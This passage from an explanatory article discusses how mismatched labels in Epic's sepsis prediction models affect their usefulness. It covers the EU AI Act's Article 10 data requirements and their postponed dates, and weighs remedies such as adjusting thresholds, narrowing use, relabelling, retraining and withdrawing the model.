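Reuse of this kind happens wherever a dataset becomes a benchmark, as the interpreter datasets did in sign language research. Each paper that uses a benchmark adds another score to compare with, which gives the next team one more reason to use it.

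Researchers need a common standard to tell whether one sepsis model is better than another. But versions of Sepsis-3 differ, so results that use it are less comparable than they appear. Researchers could keep the common label for comparison and publish a second result on a label closer to what users need. For instance, testing the scores a model gave before treatment uses only the times of orders, which hospitals already record.

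### What European law will require

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems. Developers must have suitable practices for choosing, collecting and labelling data, and these must cover their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as a sepsis alert may do when it prompts an order for antibiotics.

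If these rules had applied to the first sepsis model, Epic would have had to state its assumption that sepsis begins when a clinician intervenes. A reviewer who saw that assumption next to the words "early warning" could have objected before any hospital installed the model. Article 10 also requires data to be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose".

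However, the developer decides the intended purpose. If that purpose is to predict Sepsis-3, then Sepsis-3 labels are relevant, and the seven-hour gap between onset and recommended treatment falls outside it. Article 10 does not require the developer to ask clinicians or patients what they need.

The rules aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley gives medical devices as an example of such products, so a sepsis model sold in Europe as a medical device would probably come under the 2028 date. The Act does not cover American hospitals that use such a model on their own patients.

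If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This exemption could discourage corrections. A developer that replaces a poor label and redesigns the model may have to meet every requirement at once, but has no new duties if it leaves the label alone. Developers who expect to make such a change can avoid this by doing it before the deadline.

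### Choosing a remedy

A hospital or developer that discovers a mismatch has several options, and the sepsis model provides some evidence on each.

| Remedy | Who can do it | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the threshold | The hospital | The balance between false alarms and missed cases | The order in which the model ranks patients |
| Narrow the use | The hospital | Alerts in places where the model does badly | Patients elsewhere, who get no warning |
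| Add a second target | Researchers or the vendor | A need that the main label omits | A decision about which target should trigger an alert |
| Relabel and retrain | The vendor, or a hospital with its own model | What the model learns to predict | Any fault in the new label |
| Withdraw | The hospital | False alarms and false reassurance | Cases that the model would have caught |

Changing the threshold is quick, and hospitals need to do it anyway whenever they install a new version. But it only changes how far down the model's ranking of patients the alerts go. If the model ranks patients no better than chance before treatment begins, every threshold will catch about the same share of people with and without sepsis. Even for the second version, Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

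Narrowing a system's use works better when its performance varies in a known way. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports on a study of nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, before Epic released the second version. The model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, and the researchers suggested that it might be most useful in hospitals whose patients were less severely ill. The second version has a similar weakness. In the evaluation by Dutta and colleagues, its AU-ROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

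A hospital could therefore limit alerts to the emergency department. Some patients there would still lack a usable score, because Epic advises against relying on the model in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases began in that period. Hospitals can also limit what they use alerts for. Staff would need to check four to eight alerts to find one case of sepsis at any point in a patient's stay, but 21 to 35 to find one in the next 12 hours, so the score is better suited to putting patients on a watch list than to deciding to start antibiotics.

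A second target would be worth adding, at first only to test the model. Doctors could mark when they would want a warning in a few hundred records, and the hospital could check how many alerts came before that time. If the model did badly, the vendor would have evidence for retraining it. Training on both targets from the start would be riskier, because the doctors' answers might encourage antibiotics for people who don't need them.

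Relabelling addresses the cause most directly, and the second sepsis model suggests that it can help. But Epic changed the label, the type of model and the training method together, so the improvement can't be credited to the label alone. Local training doesn't fully explain the improvement either, since the version without it that Tuttle and colleagues tested still reached 0.86 by the usual measure. The health-cost algorithm provides clearer evidence because researchers changed only the label.

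Withdrawing a system is the right choice when its users learn nothing new from it and a better one is available. The first version at Michigan fit that description when used to prompt treatment. However, Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower after staff began to receive alerts based on the model. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes, so the lower odds may only reflect staff starting to record milder cases.

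Hospitals that still use the first version can find out which result applies to them by repeating the before-treatment test on their own records. If their figures resemble Michigan's, they have little reason to keep the alerts. Switching them off overnight could still cause trouble, because staff may have built routines around them. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. Their sites replaced the old model with the new one and did not change the rest of the routine.
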